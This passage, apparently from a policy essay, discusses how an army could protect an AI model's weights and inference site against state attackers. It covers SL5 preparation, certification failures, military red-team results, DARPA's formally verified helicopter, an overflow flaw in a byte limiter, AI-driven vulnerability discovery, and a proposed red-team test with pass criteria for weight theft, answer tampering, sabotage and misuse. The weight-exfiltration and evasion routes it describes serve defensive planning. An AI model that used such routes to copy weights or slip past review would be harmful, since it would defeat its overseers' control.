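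Comer and Young say that engineers can reconcile security with usability if they consider both from the start. They also say that agreeing on a strategy first saves money and can shorten the work from two months to two days, though they seem to mean planning rather than construction. Their slides include praise from an unnamed executive but no test with real users, so they are weak evidence that analysts would accept the resulting system.

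The SL5 Task Force has a better reply, which is to prepare AI companies to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. It wants the slow parts ready by 2028 or 2029. Companies would build suitable rooms and order suitable chips now but impose the strictest working rules only when the danger justified them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to give the US government and industry the same option. Delaying the strictest rules would postpone the loss of speed but not the cost of the buildings and chips. The risk is that a state could steal the model before the switch and would still have it afterwards.

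Less demanding protection is available sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised crime and insiders and estimates that an organisation could introduce them within 6 to 12 months. An army could use these controls while it waits for an SL5 site, but it couldn't rely on them to stop a leading state.

RAND recommends its inference data centre design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions rule out many other tasks. An army could keep routine work on its ordinary classified servers and send only its most sensitive work to the secure site. But if the secure site is too slow, busy analysts will be tempted to label their questions as routine.

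The army should also ask what the site would protect. If anyone can download the 70-billion-parameter model, a foreign state has no need to steal the weights, and the site would protect only the reports and the soundness of the answers. If the army has trained the model on secret reports, it could reasonably accept slow answers, at least for work that can wait until morning.

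## How could anyone know that the protections hold against a state?

If nobody has detected a break-in at the army's server, either the protections work or an intruder has stayed hidden. Suppose the army thinks there is a 50% chance that a leading state has got in, and that it would notice one in ten such break-ins. A year without an alarm would lower that probability only to about 47%.

States keep their successes secret for as long as they can. Crypto AG's customers bought weakened machines for decades. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, according to the Washington Post, and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it.

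Most published attacks, such as TEE.fail, come from small academic teams. A state can presumably do everything these teams have done, and outsiders don't know what else it can do. But the teams attack their own servers in unguarded laboratories, so a published attack doesn't prove that a spy could do the same at a guarded site.

### What a certificate covers

Certification requires a laboratory to test a product against a list of requirements. The FIPS 140-3 standard covers modules that hold encryption keys. The Common Criteria, which 35 countries recognise, cover many kinds of product, including firewalls and operating systems. In the United States, the NSA runs the Common Criteria programme, and agencies must choose commercial security products for national security systems from its approved list.

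In February 2024, the programme certified two Ivanti products that control network access while hackers were exploiting flaws in them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) explains how this happened. The laboratory searched public records for known flaws in October 2023. Ivanti disclosed four serious flaws in the following months, and the laboratory did some retesting on 6 February. Two days later Ivanti disclosed a fifth, which officials did not know about when they certified the products on 23 February. Both products were still on the list in July 2025 because the programme had no policy for removing them.

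The vendor also helps choose which features the laboratory tests. An army could therefore buy an approved device to encrypt its traffic even though the laboratory had tested it only as a router, and the list of approved devices would not clearly show this.

Certification can miss flaws even in products that laboratories examine closely. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab extracted a secret key from an Infineon security chip by measuring its radio emissions. The flaw he exploited had been in Infineon's software for 14 years and went undetected in about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels.

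In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, criticised the programme for offering no evidence that certification makes products more secure, as FCW (2006) reported. A certificate is still useful for rejecting carelessly made products, but it is weak evidence that a product will withstand an attack by a state, which looks for flaws that nobody has listed.

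### Attacking the whole system

A red team is a group of testers who attack a system as an enemy would. They can find weaknesses between products that are sound on their own, such as a good encryptor with a password that is easy to guess.

The GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests of American weapons from 2012 to 2017. Testers found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. Two testers got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. When testers kept rebooting one system, its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed on its own.

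Recent results are better but still poor. In 2025, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, judged whether 12 systems could survive enemy attack. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of vulnerabilities to hacking. Over the previous nine years, only 30% of the systems it judged were survivable. Twelve systems are too few to show a trend, and the ratings also cover threats other than hacking.

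DOT&E considered only 16 of the 26 tests fully adequate, and some networks were off-limits to the testers. DOT&E also lacked the data to judge whether the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand a cyberattack.

The Pentagon's red teams have lagged behind the most capable attackers for years. DOT&E reported this gap in 2018, according to ExecutiveGov. In *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022, DOT&E attributes the teams' limited ability to imitate states to persistent shortages of staff and resources. A year later, DOT&E reported that fairly simple radio attacks had critically disrupted missions, and it again asked for more red-team resources.

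In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its workforce and drop any work that the law didn't require, according to GAO (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight".

If a red team breaks in within a day, a state can too. The army learns much less if the team still hasn't broken in after two weeks, because a state can keep trying for years.

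### The helicopter that the hackers couldn't take over

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) gave its red team far more help than usual. The programme used a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start, the red team took control of both. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the red team took over the helicopter within an hour. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, the red team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

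The engineers then rebuilt much of the software using formal methods, the mathematical proof techniques that RAND also wants for its data centre. They based the mission computer on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Researchers had already proved that seL4 keeps programs in separate partitions. The engineers put the communication, encryption and mission software into partitions of their own and left the camera software on ordinary Linux in another. They assumed an enemy would capture the camera partition and designed the rest to survive that.

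According to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016), the red team came from the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS. It had the source code and all the design documents, and its members sat in on design meetings. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes three 18-month phases, each ending with an attack.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes the main test of the rebuilt helicopter:

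1. The red team attacked it for six weeks and failed to get in.
2. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera partition. The attackers had full administrator rights there but could not get out or disturb anything else.
3. The team repeated this attack in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed again.

The attacks in flight included a virus from a USB device of the kind a mechanic might plug in, and malicious camera software meant to change the route. In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team found no memory errors or breaks in isolation in the verified components it assessed, and concluded that the aircraft resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

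This is probably the best public evidence that a military system can withstand skilled, well-informed hackers. But DARPA overstates the case when it says its tools can prove the absence of exploitable flaws in nearly all of the department's systems. Klein and colleagues, who worked on the project, write that much of the aircraft's software had no proof and that nobody had proved the whole system secure. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such a proof, and the engineers relied on the mission computer to shield it. They also excluded radio jamming and attacks by anyone who had taken over an authorised user's identity. The attacks that Klein and colleagues describe all worked through software, so the test shows little about whether the system could withstand an enemy who attaches a probe to its memory.

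The method has spread slowly. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified mission software for several drones on seL4, but only in a simulation that included real hardware. The Senate Armed Services Committee drew attention to formal methods in its report on the 2026 defence bill (quoted in Shull, 2026).

### What does a proof cover?

Suppose the army builds a device that lets at most 54 million bytes leave the site each day, equivalent to the limit of 5 kilobits per second discussed earlier. A programmer writes a simple rule that adds the size of the next file to the total already sent and lets the file through if the sum is no more than 54 million.

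The device stores numbers in 32 bits, so it can't count past 4,294,967,295 and starts again at zero. If the site has already sent 10 million bytes and a thief tries to send a file of 4.29 billion bytes, the sum should be 4.3 billion. The device instead calculates 5,032,704 and lets the file through. Seventeen files of about this size would contain the army's whole model.

A tester who tried thousands of ordinary files would probably miss this error. Someone who tried to prove that the total never exceeds 54 million would get stuck at the addition, where the claim is false. If the programmer instead compares the file's size with the remaining allowance, the proof works and covers every possible sequence of files, including those no tester would think of.

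The proof doesn't show that 54 million is a sensible limit, or that no data leave by another route. It also assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes. Klein and colleagues' proofs for seL4 show that a program in one partition can't read or alter another's data without permission, if engineers have configured the system correctly. They don't cover timing side channels. They also assume that memory returns whatever the processor last wrote to it. An attacker with the DDRop interposer can make that assumption false, and the guarantee would then no longer apply to the machine, even though the proof itself would still be correct.

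The other limit of formal proof is the size of the program it can cover. The original proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years for roughly 9,000 lines of code. Linux has about 40 million lines, so a proof at the same rate would take around 90,000 person-years. Formal proof therefore suits small, critical parts, such as the traffic limiter, the guard between two networks, or the program that decides whether to release the weight key. RAND likewise reserves it for the parts of its design that need the highest assurance.

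### AI finds the flaws and helps to fix them

In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. Several hundred attempts by the model to use the flaws produced only two working attacks. In April, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working attacks in a repeat of the experiment.

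Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and weaknesses in smartphone firmware. In one hypervisor, it found a flaw that let a virtual machine write to the host's memory, although it could not turn this into a complete attack. A stranger who rented a virtual machine on the army's leased server might use such a flaw to take over the hypervisor. That risk makes it more important to keep the hypervisor out of the trusted computing base.

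Meserole (2026), of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, argues that these abilities follow a long trend. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year, and they were largely right. An army should therefore expect its enemies' tools in 2028 to be much better than those its red team used in 2026.

Defenders can use the same models, and they can often start earlier because they have the source code before anyone else. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

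AI should also make proofs take much less work. AI systems can already write very long mathematical proofs that a computer checks, and proofs about programs use similar tools. RAND has studied whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). It also funds a practical trial, described in Galois' *High Voltage*, that attempts to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code much faster than people could by hand. The code sets up encrypted connections. It is a tiny part of Linux, but an attacker who can't get past the encryption can't reach many of the flaws behind it.

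It is hard to tell whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Attackers need only one flaw, and each published patch helps them find one, because an AI model can compare the old and new versions of a program. A site that imports patches once a month gives them up to a month to exploit the flaw. Proofs become more useful to defenders as AI improves, because even a better model can't find a kind of flaw that a proof has correctly ruled out.

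Hurried patching can also do damage. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, among others. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the patching of flaws that AI had found. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a faulty update without first testing it on a small group of customers. An army with several servers can reduce this risk by patching one and watching it for a few hours before patching the others.

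### A test that would tell the army something

Outsiders still have no reliable way to check AI companies' claims about their own security, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked more than 20 experts what the field should do next, and standards for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. The recommendation still makes sense, because the usual exercises reveal little about whether protections would hold against a state.

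An informative test could start with 100 attackers, a year and $10 million, the upper end of RAND's fourth tier. Nobody is likely to spend the $1 billion of the fifth tier on a test. The organisers could instead give the attackers some of the things that a leading state would buy or steal, much as DARPA gave its red team the camera partition:

- the source code and building plans
- an unpublished flaw in the hypervisor
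- a stolen key for signing firmware
- a server with an interposer already inside
- a technician and an analyst who secretly cooperate

The organisers must give the attackers inside help, because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence operations as highly feasible for attackers in all five tiers. The organisers should add one kind of help at a time, so that the army learns which addition lets the attackers compromise the site. A site that attackers can compromise only with both a technician's help and a signing key is much stronger than one they can compromise with the technician's help alone.

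The army should publish the criteria for passing before the test begins. In the GAO's 2018 review, some officials dismissed their testers' findings as unrealistic, which is harder to do if they have agreed to the rules beforehand. For the leased server, the criteria might be:

| The attackers try to | The site passes if |
|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Less than 1% of the file gets out |
| Steal the key to the weights | The key never leaves |
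| Change the model's answers about one brigade | Staff notice within a day and can identify the affected answers |
| Shut the model down | Analysts have a working model again within an hour |
| Make 20 improper searches with a valid login | Reviewers catch the analyst within a month |

The first two rows test for theft, the third for hijacking, the fourth for sabotage and the last for misuse. An army that reviews only a random 1% of searches would probably fail the misuse test.

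The test should use a copy of the site with invented reports, so that a successful attack reveals no real secrets. The physical part is dangerous if the guards are armed and don't know about it. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two security testers who had entered a courthouse under a contract with the state's courts. A few senior officers would have to know about the test and be able to stop it at once. Afterwards, the army could publish which criteria the site met, what help the attackers received and what was off-limits. It should keep the attackers' methods secret at least until it has fixed the weaknesses.

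One successful defence would still prove little. If each attack has a 20% chance of succeeding, a site will survive a single attack 80% of the time. It would take 14 independent attacks to bring its chance of surviving them all below 5%. The organisers could divide the 100 attackers into 14 groups of seven, but each group would be much weaker than the team it was supposed to imitate.

The best attackers may also withhold their best tools from a test. An intelligence service that knows a way into the army's type of server may be using it against another country, and could lose that access by revealing the method. The army should therefore ask the service to state, in secret, whether it used its best tools. If it withheld any, a pass shows only that the site withstood the tools the service was willing to reveal.
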